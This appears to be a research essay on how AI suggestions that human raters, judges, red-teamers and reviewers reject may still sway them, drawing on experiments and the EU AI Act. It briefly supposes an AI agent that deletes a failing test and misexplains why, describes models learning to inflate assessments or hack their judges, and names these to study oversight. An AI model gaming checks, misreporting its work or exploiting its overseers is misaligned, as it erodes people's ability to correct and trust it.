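People who had read the wrong explanations described the styles worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). The first group did not score significantly worse than people who had read correct explanations or people who had received no help.

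People who had seen wrong explanations were not reliably worse than any other group at classifying new buildings. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong explanations impaired this skill, partly because accuracy fell from 86 to 63 per cent when the help stopped. But accuracy fell about as much, from 88 to 65 per cent, among people who had seen no explanations. Both groups had lost a source of correct answers, which is enough to explain most of the fall.

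The experiment is therefore modest evidence that an AI's wrong explanations can keep influencing people after they stop working with it, though more in what they say about a subject than in what they can do. It provides little evidence about explanations people reject, because Spitzer and colleagues did not ask participants which ones they disbelieved. Participants could open a correct description of the architectural styles, but they could not tell that an explanation was wrong just by looking at the building, since the wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photographs.

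### What do people learn from the AI?

These results have several possible interpretations. In the tissue task, for example, a participant should call an image positive when most of its cells are dark, but may have seen the AI label images with 40 per cent dark cells as positive.

The participant may have *learned a rule* from the AI's examples, such as that a large minority of dark cells is also a sign of disease. Or they may have *shifted their threshold*, so that they still believe the original rule but more readily call borderline images "positive". They may also be *imitating* the AI by recalling the label it gave to similar images.

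Vicente and Matute also consider whether people had stopped looking carefully while the AI was on and were slow to start again. This explains the results less well. People who weren't looking carefully should also have misclassified images with 60 per cent dark cells, which are just as close to an even split, but those who had used the AI got only 1 or 2 per cent of them wrong. Vicente and Matute add that if people were gradually regaining control, they should have made fewer errors as the unaided phase went on, but in the third experiment their errors did not reliably decrease.

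The other three readings all fit the tissue results. An experiment could distinguish them if the AI made its mistakes only on images with some irrelevant mark, such as a blue border. Someone who had learned a rule about blue borders would make errors on new images with the border. Someone whose threshold had shifted would say "positive" more often on all close images, with or without the border. Someone who was imitating the AI would make errors only on images very similar to those it had mislabelled.

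For the faces, researchers could look at sad and happy groups separately. Suppose someone starts by calling 63 per cent of the sad groups sad and 37 per cent of the happy ones. If their threshold for saying "sad" shifts, these figures might rise to 69 and 43. The person now says "sad" 56 per cent of the time, about the average in the experiment, but their overall accuracy is still 63 per cent. A check on accuracy alone would therefore miss the increase in bias.

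None of this settles whether *rejected* answers teach people anything. One way to find out is to fit a simple learning model to each person's judgments:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\,(\text{AI}_t - \text{own}_t)$$

Here *b* is the person's bias, which changes after each case in proportion to the gap between the AI's answer and their own. The learning rate α can differ between answers the person accepts and answers they reject. If it is zero for rejected answers, those answers don't affect the person's later judgments. Even a small positive value could matter over a long shift. Suppose a rater would initially give every answer 53 out of 100, but an AI grader gives each one 73, and the rater rejects that score every time. With a learning rate of only 0.02, the rater's own marks would rise by nearly 8 points after 25 cases.

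A simpler analysis would relate each person's drift to how often they rejected the AI's answers. The average drift in the face experiment was 6.4 points. If only accepted answers matter, and each has the same effect, people who accepted twice as many as average should drift by about 13 points and people who accepted none should not drift. If rejected answers matter just as much, both groups should drift by about 6 points. Researchers would need to measure rejection early in the experiment, because people who have drifted towards the AI will disagree with it less often.

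Even then, people who reject a lot of bad advice may be harder to sway simply because they are better at reading faces. Researchers could again avoid this self-selection by showing some people wrong answers that almost everyone rejects, then comparing their judgments of new cases with those of people who had not seen the answers.

### How long does it last?

Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long the drift lasts, and the other experiments don't show it either. In the tissue studies, the unaided phase came directly after the AI phase. The 2026 versions, with participants recruited online, took about 14 minutes in all, and Spitzer and colleagues' whole study took about 15. The effects clearly outlast the suggestion, but they could disappear by the next morning.

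Limited evidence suggests that this kind of bias can fade. People in the face experiment were slightly biased towards answering "sad" at first, but this bias disappeared within the 150 trials they completed before interacting with the AI, even though nobody told them which answers were right. A bias learned from an AI might fade in the same way, or it might last longer because people have seen it confirmed so often. To find out, researchers would have to retest people after a day and after a week, and compare them with people who had never interacted with the AI.

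The longest observation concerns one nurse practitioner at a children's hospital in Toronto. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how Mandy Rickard assessed kidney ultrasounds while also overseeing an AI model on silent trial, meaning that its predictions did not inform care. She still became able to anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of children with a kidney condition whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

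The hospital's researchers attribute this change to repeated exposure to the model and regard it as beneficial. If they are right, a model's predictions can change a clinician's practice for years even when she leaves them unused. But Rickard was still seeing the model's output, so the case can't show how much of the change would remain if the model were removed. The case also included no comparable clinician working without the model, and three years of reading ultrasounds might have improved Rickard's judgment even without it.

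## What does this mean for training labels, red-teaming and AI-assisted review?

Other people usually act on an overseer's judgment. Developers train models on raters' labels, fix the failures that red-teamers report, and release code that reviewers have approved. If a rejected suggestion still slightly influences the overseer, it may have no effect on these later decisions, or it may change one.

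Overseers can meet a suggestion at several points in this work, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others.

| Suggestion the overseer may reject | What studies have measured | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's label or score, shown to a rater | How far labels move towards the AI's when raters are free to accept it | How far they move when raters reject it |
| The case for the wrong answer in an AI debate | How often judges end up choosing the wrong answer | Whether the wrong case still affects judges who choose the right one |
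| A model's account of its own failure, read by a red-teamer | Nothing directly | That the account narrows the red-teamer's search |
| An AI's review of code | Where reviewers look and which faults they find | The effect of comments they dismiss |
| An AI's review of a research paper | Reviewers' own reports of its influence, and the effects of rules on AI use | The effect of criticisms they dismiss |

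### A mark just above the line

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer trains a chatbot only on answers that a rater marks at 5 out of 10 or higher. A rater would have given one answer 4.8. The rater sees an automated grader's 9 and rejects it, but the 9 keeps a residual weight of 0.1, so the final mark still moves a tenth of the way towards it:

$$4.8 + 0.1 \times (9 - 4.8) = 5.22$$

The answer now passes, and the developer's records show a rater who firmly overruled the grader.

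The 0.1 is an assumption, because none of the experiments described so far measured how much weight raters gave AI scores they had judged wrong. It is modest compared with Bailey and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.32 for advice from low-quality advisors, although people were free to use that advice.

If the grader gave every answer a 9, a weight of 0.1 would lift any unaided mark between about 4.56 and 5 over the threshold. That would affect about 4 per cent of answers if unaided marks were spread evenly from 0 to 10, or 17 per cent if they clustered around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The effect therefore matters little when a developer needs raters only to separate very good answers from very bad ones, but it matters more when raters are sent the borderline cases.

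Automated graders can give higher scores than people do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The GPT-based reviewer gave an average score of 7.3, the Claude-based reviewer gave 6.1, and human reviewers gave 4.3. If people saw the GPT scores and rejected them, but still gave them a weight of 0.1 in their own scores, the human average would rise to 4.6.

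Errors that raters pick up from the grader don't cancel out over thousands of labels, as random errors partly do. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to give answers that raters score higher. Suppose the grader adds 4 points to long answers whether or not the length is useful. Raters who reject its scores but still give them a weight of 0.1 will add about 0.4 points to long answers, and the chatbot could learn to pad its answers.

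The risk is greater if the developer also trains the model that makes the suggestions. For example, a model might write assessments of answers and be rewarded whenever the rater passes the answer. If the rater gives a failing 4.8 after an honest assessment but a passing 5.22 after rejecting an inflated one, only the inflated assessment is rewarded. Over many rounds, training would favour assessments that still influence raters after being rejected, even though nobody intended this and the records would show raters repeatedly overruling the model.

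This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental finding. But there is evidence for a more general problem, *judge hacking*, in which AI systems learn to exploit the weaknesses of whoever judges them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues in which AI debaters learned to do this during training with a weaker AI as the judge.

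### Labels that people made with an AI's help

Annotation experiments show how much suggestions can change a dataset when people are free to accept them. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main dataset, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions.

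Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40 per cent were also chosen by a majority of workers who could not see the suggestions. When workers could see them, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen displayed them. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who had based their decision on data, went from 4 to 19. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

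The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model misses right labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions.

The unaided labels were not necessarily better, because the task was subjective, the workers were not experts, and GPT-4's suggestions may have covered things they missed. But labels that a model helped to produce are a poor test of that model, even if its suggestions improved them.

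Most of this shift probably came from people accepting suggestions, so it is weak evidence about rejection. But workers also said whether the suggestions for each excerpt were accurate, which is some of the data a study of rejection would need. Researchers could take the excerpts where a worker called the suggestions inaccurate and check whether that worker's labels were still closer to the suggestions than the labels of people who saw none.

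In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with definite answers, which was to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the task's definitions.

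Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer than the other participants did. People may therefore accept a suggestion only because rejecting it is more work. Whether the AI's first three figures were all wrong or all right made no detectable difference to how people treated the other seven, so early mistakes did not seem to make them more cautious.

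Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's figures, so it can't measure how much those figures still influenced the people who rejected them. Researchers could study this by comparing the wrong corrections people typed with the wrong answers of people who worked without the AI, to see whether the corrections are closer to the AI's figures.

Some annotation teams already try to keep people's judgments separate from the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, in which annotators saw the model's labels only after making their first judgments. The model could still help afterwards. For example, it picked out a remark in Italian that something didn't look vegetarian, which annotators hadn't recognized as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

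### Why more reviewers may not help

Developers often deal with unreliable raters by hiring more of them and taking the majority view. This works well if the raters make their mistakes independently. When each of five reviewers has a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five see the same wrong suggestion and it lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 60 per cent, the majority is right only about 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than one reviewer who never saw the suggestion. Matching five reviewers at 70 per cent would take about two dozen at 60 per cent. If the suggestion lowered each reviewer's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority of five would be right only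 about 32 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers would lower that figure further.

These accuracies are also illustrative, and they describe only the cases where the suggestion is wrong. A correct suggestion could help on the others. If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, and seeing a correct suggestion raises each reviewer's accuracy to 80 per cent, the majority's accuracy over all cases would rise from 84 to 88 per cent. A developer who checked only this average would correctly conclude that the suggestions had helped overall, but would miss that the majority's error rate had doubled from 16 to 32 per cent on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the ones that most need a human check.

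Developers who look at agreement between reviewers would be misled too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five unaided workers endorsed 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38 per cent when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Much of that agreement came from the five people seeing the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable.

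Reviewers who each consult a different AI about a paper may still all have to resist a similar opinion. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

### Hearing the case for the wrong answer

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. When one answer is right, the judge always hears a case for the wrong one and has to discard it.

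Carro and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people, on subjects few non-experts know well. One pair of statements, for example, concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Some people chose a statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others discussed the question with a single AI advocate, assigned either the true statement or the false one. Carro and colleagues treat the single advocate as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback.

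| | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Initially correct, then talked out of it | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Initially wrong, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

The single advocate changed people's minds for the worse about as easily as for the better. The debate mostly changed them for the better, even though everyone in it had read a case for the false statement. Perhaps a wrong case does less harm when it comes with a rebuttal and a rival explanation, as research on retracted information would suggest.

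The improvement after debate was statistically reliable, but accuracy only reached 57.6 per cent, which with 92 people can't be confidently distinguished from a coin toss. The debate group also started out less accurate than the other group, which left it more room to improve.

An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it, in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI advisor. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the single advisor. Debate's advantage was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

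Rahman and colleagues also separated the sessions by what the single advisor argued. When people started with the right answer and the advisor argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer 49.3 per cent of the time. When the advisor agreed with them, they kept it 89.6 per cent of the time. Since about one in ten abandoned a right answer even when the advisor supported it, wrong advice can't explain every switch.

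People who switch to the wrong answer have failed to reject it. It is harder to tell whether the wrong answer still sways people who do reject it, because a choice between two statements doesn't show any remaining doubt. Confidence ratings may show some of it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after a debate, and from 57 to 73 after a single advocate. The argument that people rejected in the debate may have limited the rise. But people who have heard both sides often should be less sure, and Rahman and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better after debates.

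An argument that people have rejected might also affect what they believe about related facts. Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people a different question on the subject of the debate they had read, and 58 per cent answered correctly. The 95 per cent interval ran from 49 to 67 per cent, so the debate may have helped with the related question or made no difference. To test whether a rejected argument still influences people, researchers could show some people only the argument for the true statement and others the whole debate, then ask both groups about claims that only the losing side had made.

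### A model's account of its own failure

Suppose a red-teamer finds that an AI agent has deleted a test that its code was failing. When asked why, the agent writes that it misread an ambiguous instruction. The red-teamer checks the instruction, finds it clear, and dismisses the explanation.

The red-teamer still doesn't know why the agent deleted the test. They might spend the next hour rewording other instructions to see whether any cause trouble, and never try giving the agent an impossible deadline, which would have revealed that it cheats under pressure. This would combine two of the mechanisms described earlier, since the red-teamer has no replacement explanation and less time for other ideas.

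No experiment seems to have tested whether red-teamers stay swayed by suggestions they have rejected. In a simple test, researchers would give two teams the same model with a known hidden flaw, show one team a false explanation of an early failure, and record which kinds of attack each team tried. They should count the attacks as well as the flaws found, because a team could spend an hour on the false explanation and still find the flaw by luck.

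*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, "shared blind spots". It sets out Google DeepMind's view that red-teamers should be separate from the people who build a model's defences to reduce this risk, but does not measure the effect of separating them.

They also suggest giving red-teamers full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The two recommendations are in tension. Full knowledge saves time, but it usually comes with the developers' own ideas about where the defences are weak, and a red-teamer who thinks those ideas are wrong may still organise the search around them. A developer with enough staff could brief one team fully and another not at all, and compare the failures they find.

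### AI reviews of code

There is better evidence that an AI's review affects where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some reviews alone, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault.

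Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who started from either kind of automatic review commented mostly on the places it mentioned. GPT-4's reviews increased the number of minor problems they reported but not the number of serious ones, and did not save them time. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Current models are also much better at finding faults than GPT-4 was.

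The developers kept 89 per cent of the problems GPT-4 raised, so the result mainly concerns comments they agreed with. It shows that a suggestion can steer a reviewer's attention, but not whether a rejected suggestion does. Tufano and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of the developers' activity, which might show how long they spent on the comments they dropped and whether they then neglected the rest of the program.

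Many developers may prefer to see an AI's review before doing their own, the order that most exposes them to being swayed by it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried one tool that presented an AI's review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Overall they preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The preference is understandable, since a review is most useful to someone who doesn't know the code, but that person is also the least able to tell when the review is wrong.

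### AI reviews of research papers

The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI-assisted review on a much larger scale, adding a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI gave no scores or recommendations, and human reviewers could read its comments alongside their own.

When Biswas and colleagues surveyed reviewers and the senior researchers who supervised them, 13.8 per cent agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 per cent disagreed. This is weak evidence that the majority were unaffected. Koehler and Beauregard's students, after seeing someone else's guess at a date, couldn't report the date they would have given without it. Reviewers asked whether an AI's critique changed their view must likewise judge what they would have thought without it. Every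 paper in the full review process got an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

The survey does suggest what kinds of influence to look for. Respondents thought the AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. A reviewer who dismisses an AI's complaint about a missing comparison could still come to see the paper as careless, or spend so long checking the complaint that they miss an error in the main proof.

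A randomised experiment found almost no effect, but it tested something different, the effect of changing the rules on language model use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules for reviewers at ICML, another large machine learning conference. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate a paper or draft a review. Acceptance rates were 27.0 per cent under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the looser rules, and average scores were almost identical.

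In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited use admitted at least one forbidden use. The permitted uses were not supposed to produce a verdict that a reviewer could reject. An average can also stay the same even if AI critiques make reviewers too harsh on some papers and too kind to others.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether 108 researchers stuck too closely to their own first scores when they had reason to revise them. Their revised scores did not differ detectably from those of a control group. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to scores suggested by an AI. Reviewers revising their own scores may know which objection no longer holds, whereas an AI's score often comes with no reasons that they could examine and discard.

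ICLR kept AI feedback out of reviewers' first judgments by emailing it after they had submitted their reviews. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which suggested how to make vague comments clearer or more specific. Reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews in the trial. Because the feedback was about the review and not the paper, reviewers who ignored it were not left with an AI verdict on the paper that could still sway them.

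### The right to override

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on people's ability to reject the output of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee these systems to "disregard, override or reverse the output" where appropriate. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

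The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The actual dates depend on what the EU's legislators decided about that proposal.

The power to override is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Suppose a company interviews applicants who score at least 60 out of 100. A screening tool gives someone a 30. The recruiter reads the application, decides that the score is absurd, and replaces it with their own. They would have given a 62 without the tool, but the rejected 30 keeps a weight of 0.1:

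$$62 + 0.1 \times (30 - 62) = 58.8$$

The applicant gets no interview, even though the recruiter used the power Article 14 protects and overrode the tool. The override removed nine-tenths of the tool's error, so the safeguard mostly worked. An applicant whom the recruiter thought was worth a 75 would have got an interview.

The article's warning about automation bias concerns people who follow a system too readily. The recruiter overrode the tool, so may feel that the warning doesn't apply. A regulator can't learn whether overrides work just by counting them, because the replacement scores may still lean towards the tool's. To check for this, the company could have other recruiters score a random sample of the same applications without the tool.

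Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by facial recognition. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks keep the two people from influencing each other, but both still start from the system's match. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so 1 per cent of the time. If seeing the system's match raised each person's error rate to 30 per cent, both would confirm a false match 9 per cent of the time.

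## Do warnings, corrections and incentives protect reviewers?

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which makes sense only if awareness helps them resist it. Warning reviewers about the bias is the cheapest of several protections that leave the suggestion on the screen and are meant to change how reviewers use it. A company could also tell reviewers that a tool is unreliable, correct its false claims, have reviewers argue against them, or pay reviewers for being right.

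Warnings, corrections and incentives have each helped in at least one experiment. But some experiments tested only people who were free to accept wrong advice, and a protection that makes people accept less wrong advice may not help someone who has already rejected it.

| Protection | Information in the test | Had people rejected it? | Compared with people who never saw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the AI | Wrong AI labels | No, they were free to accept it | In one experiment of three |
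| Discrediting the source | False claims in news articles | Yes (source discredited, claim retracted, or both) | Yes |
| Correction with a reminder | False causes of news events | Yes (retracted) | No |
| Arguing the opposite | A price; an invented study | Partly for the price; yes for the study (retracted) | No, but one experiment recorded earlier opinions |
| Pay for accuracy | Wrong AI answers | No, they were free to accept it | Yes |

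### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with their tissue-classification task, in which an AI always mislabels one kind of image. In the first, 175 students worked with the AI. One group read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how many of the images mislabelled by the AI each group got wrong.

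| Experiment | What people read | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups always did better than the unwarned ones, but several of the differences could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group reliably beat the uninformed group only in the second half of the phase with the AI. It never reliably beat the "80% correct" group, so there is little evidence that stating an error rate works better than stating the matching accuracy. In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with the AI made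 far more errors than people without it.

The warning used in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments probably reduced the bias people kept after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did in the third experiment, because unwarned users of the AI did reliably worse than people who had never had it, while warned users did not. That isn't enough evidence, because the warned and unwarned users did not reliably differ from each other. But since both experiments used the same warning, it is reasonable to combine their results, weighting each by its precision. Combined, they show an error rate about 12 percentage points lower among warned people once the AI was off, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 5 to 18.

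It is less clear whether the warning helped with labels that people had rejected. In the second experiment, warned people accepted fewer wrong labels, which could be the whole reason they repeated fewer of the errors later. In the third, warned and unwarned people accepted wrong labels about equally often, yet the warned group seemed to repeat fewer of them. Perhaps a warning can help people stop repeating the AI's errors once the AI is gone, even if it is too weak to change their decisions while they can see the label. But the difference was only 9 points, and the true value could be close to zero.

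In the first experiment, the messages about accuracy did not make people worse at classifying the images that the AI labelled correctly. In other research, Collins had observed that whatever made people resist an AI's wrong recommendations also made them resist its right ones. Participants in the tissue task could avoid this because they could see which labels were wrong. On a harder task, a warning might do more harm. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

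### Why did warnings fail against autocomplete?

In the autocomplete study, warning people that the writing assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. The most obvious difference from tissue labelling is that someone who distrusts a tissue label can look at the cells again, and there is nothing similar to look at for an argument about the death penalty.

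Older research on anchoring fits this explanation. Mussweiler and Strack describe experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people learned that a number might distort their estimates, and even in which direction, but were influenced just as much. Those participants had no way of working out the right answer either.

Researchers could test this by showing the tissue images too briefly for people to judge them properly. If warnings help only when people can check what the AI tells them, the warning should then stop helping. Researchers could also have the writing assistant cite false statistics and put the real ones in a table beside the essay. A warning should then start to help.

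The wording of a warning may matter too. People told that an AI makes errors have a reason to check each label, while people told that it is biased may only try to resist an influence they can't feel. An experiment could test this by swapping the two messages, telling writers how many of the assistant's factual claims are false and telling participants in the tissue task only that the AI leans towards "positive".

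A third possibility, more worrying for overseers, is that warnings make people accept fewer suggestions but don't weaken the influence of the ones they reject. Warnings would then look useful in studies like the tissue experiments, which counted wrong classifications, many of them from people who accepted the AI's label. They would look useless in studies like the autocomplete one, which measured opinions on a scale that can also pick up small shifts in people who accepted nothing. To test this, researchers could ask tissue participants to estimate the percentage of dark cells, and check whether warned people who reject a label still give estimates that lean towards it.

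There is some evidence that warnings can reduce the influence of information people have rejected. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, describe a study by Ecker and colleagues on retracted claims. An advance warning that explained the continued influence effect, with examples, worked better than a general reminder that people don't always check information before releasing it. Even the specific warning didn't remove all of the influence.

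### Discrediting the source

Reviewers might discard a suggestion more easily if they had reason to distrust its source. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested this on 292 people, each of whom read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher said a blood pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then said the claim was false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, did both, or did not respond. A fifth version never mentioned the claim.

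After a one-minute puzzle, participants answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 10 for how much they relied on the claim.

| Version of the article | Average reliance | Difference from never seeing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim never mentioned | 4.11 | |
| Claim left unchallenged | 6.87 | +2.76 |
| Source discredited | 5.17 | +1.06 |
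| Claim corrected | 4.62 | +0.51 |
| Both | 4.17 | +0.06 (not statistically reliable) |

Discrediting the researcher left 38 per cent of the claim's influence, and correcting the claim left 18 per cent. Doing both left no detectable influence, which is rare in this research. Ecker and colleagues caution that the claims were plausible enough for people to half-believe them anyway, which may have left little room to detect a remaining effect.

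Their second experiment, with 564 people, tested the effect of discrediting a source without correcting its claim. The source was either a person or a media outlet, and the article revealed either a conflict of interest or a history of false claims. Between 30 and 44 per cent of the influence remained. A history of false claims damaged a person's credibility more than an outlet's, perhaps because readers expect a magazine to get some things wrong. People may make similar allowances for an AI tool that produces thousands of findings a day.

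Some of this remaining influence may be reasonable. A researcher with a conflict of interest can still be right about a drug, so readers who give the claim a little weight aren't necessarily making a mistake. A rater who learns that an automated grader scores long answers too high has a reason to discount a 9 it gave to a long answer, but still doesn't know whether that score is too high. Telling the rater that the 9 is wrong, and why the grader tends to make that mistake, would be closer to the combination that worked.

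Discrediting a source also makes people less inclined to believe its next claim. When the source was a person with a history of false claims, participants' belief in that person's new claims fell from 5.9 to 4.1 out of 10. This distrust is useful if an AI tool is unreliable, but if the tool is usually right, reviewers who have heard about its worst mistakes may dismiss its next good finding.

### Corrections that say what really happened

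A bare denial may not be enough, because a reviewer who learns only that `retry_payment` is sound still has no explanation for the double charges. Siebert and Siebert report that corrections giving an alternative explanation generally work better than simple retractions. They also cite advice that the alternative should explain as much as the false claim did and be about as complex. Telling the reviewer that customers can press the Pay button twice before the page reloads meets that standard.

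Whoever writes the correction must also decide whether to repeat the false claim. Repeating it could make it more familiar and so more believable. But if the correction leaves the claim out, readers may not connect the two and may end up believing both.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches while tracking the eye movements of 74 students. Each student read 12 news stories in two parts. The first part gave a cause for an event, for example that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second part either did not correct this, reported that lightning had started the fire, or reminded readers of the arson story, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then reported the lightning.

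| Second part of the story | Reliance on the arson claim (0 to 1) | Recalled the arson claim | Recalled that the story had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 73% | |
| Lightning, no reminder | 0.55 | 53% | 32% |
| Lightning, with reminder | 0.49 | 65% | 53% |

(The column headings use the bushfire as an example, but the figures cover all the stories.)

People who read the reminder remembered the false cause better but relied on it less. They also read the second part slightly faster, at 219 words per minute compared with 210. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the reminder made it easier to connect the new information with the old.

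However, only the version with the reminder stated outright that arson was not the cause. Readers of the other version had to infer this from the lightning. The explicit denial could therefore explain the improvement, which was small and only just statistically significant. The 0.49 also doesn't measure residual influence, because some people would want more spending on arson prevention whatever had caused this fire, and the experiment had no group that never read about arson to compare against.

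Still, remembering the false claim did not seem to do any harm. If an AI review tool withdraws a finding that a reviewer has already read, it is probably better to keep the finding visible, marked as false and next to the real cause, than to replace it without comment. This only works once someone knows the real cause, and in scalable oversight often nobody does when the reviewer has to decide.

### Arguing the opposite

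Reviewers can argue against a suggestion without knowing the right answer. In the *consider-the-opposite* procedure, a person who has seen a suggestion lists reasons it may be wrong before giving their own judgment. The rater who sees a 9 might have to list three faults in the chatbot's answer before entering a mark.

Mussweiler and Strack asked half their car experts to do this, and it cut the gap between estimates made after high and low figures by two-thirds. The experts had already said whether the customer's figure was too high or too low, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing suggestions that people have judged wrong. But every expert heard a figure before valuing the car, so the experiment can't show whether either group returned to the estimate it would have given without hearing one.

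The procedure also depends on what arguments people can think of. The experts found an average of 2.7 arguments against the high figure but only 1.3 against the low one, which was nearer to what they thought the car was worth. Those who found more arguments against the high figure tended to give lower estimates, though with so few experts this link could be due to chance. A reviewer who knows little about the subject might find no good arguments.

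Later results are mixed. In an experiment reported in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people evaluated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from 74 to 68 per cent. Their average rating for service also fell, from 5.30 to 5.09, but this change was too small to be reliable.

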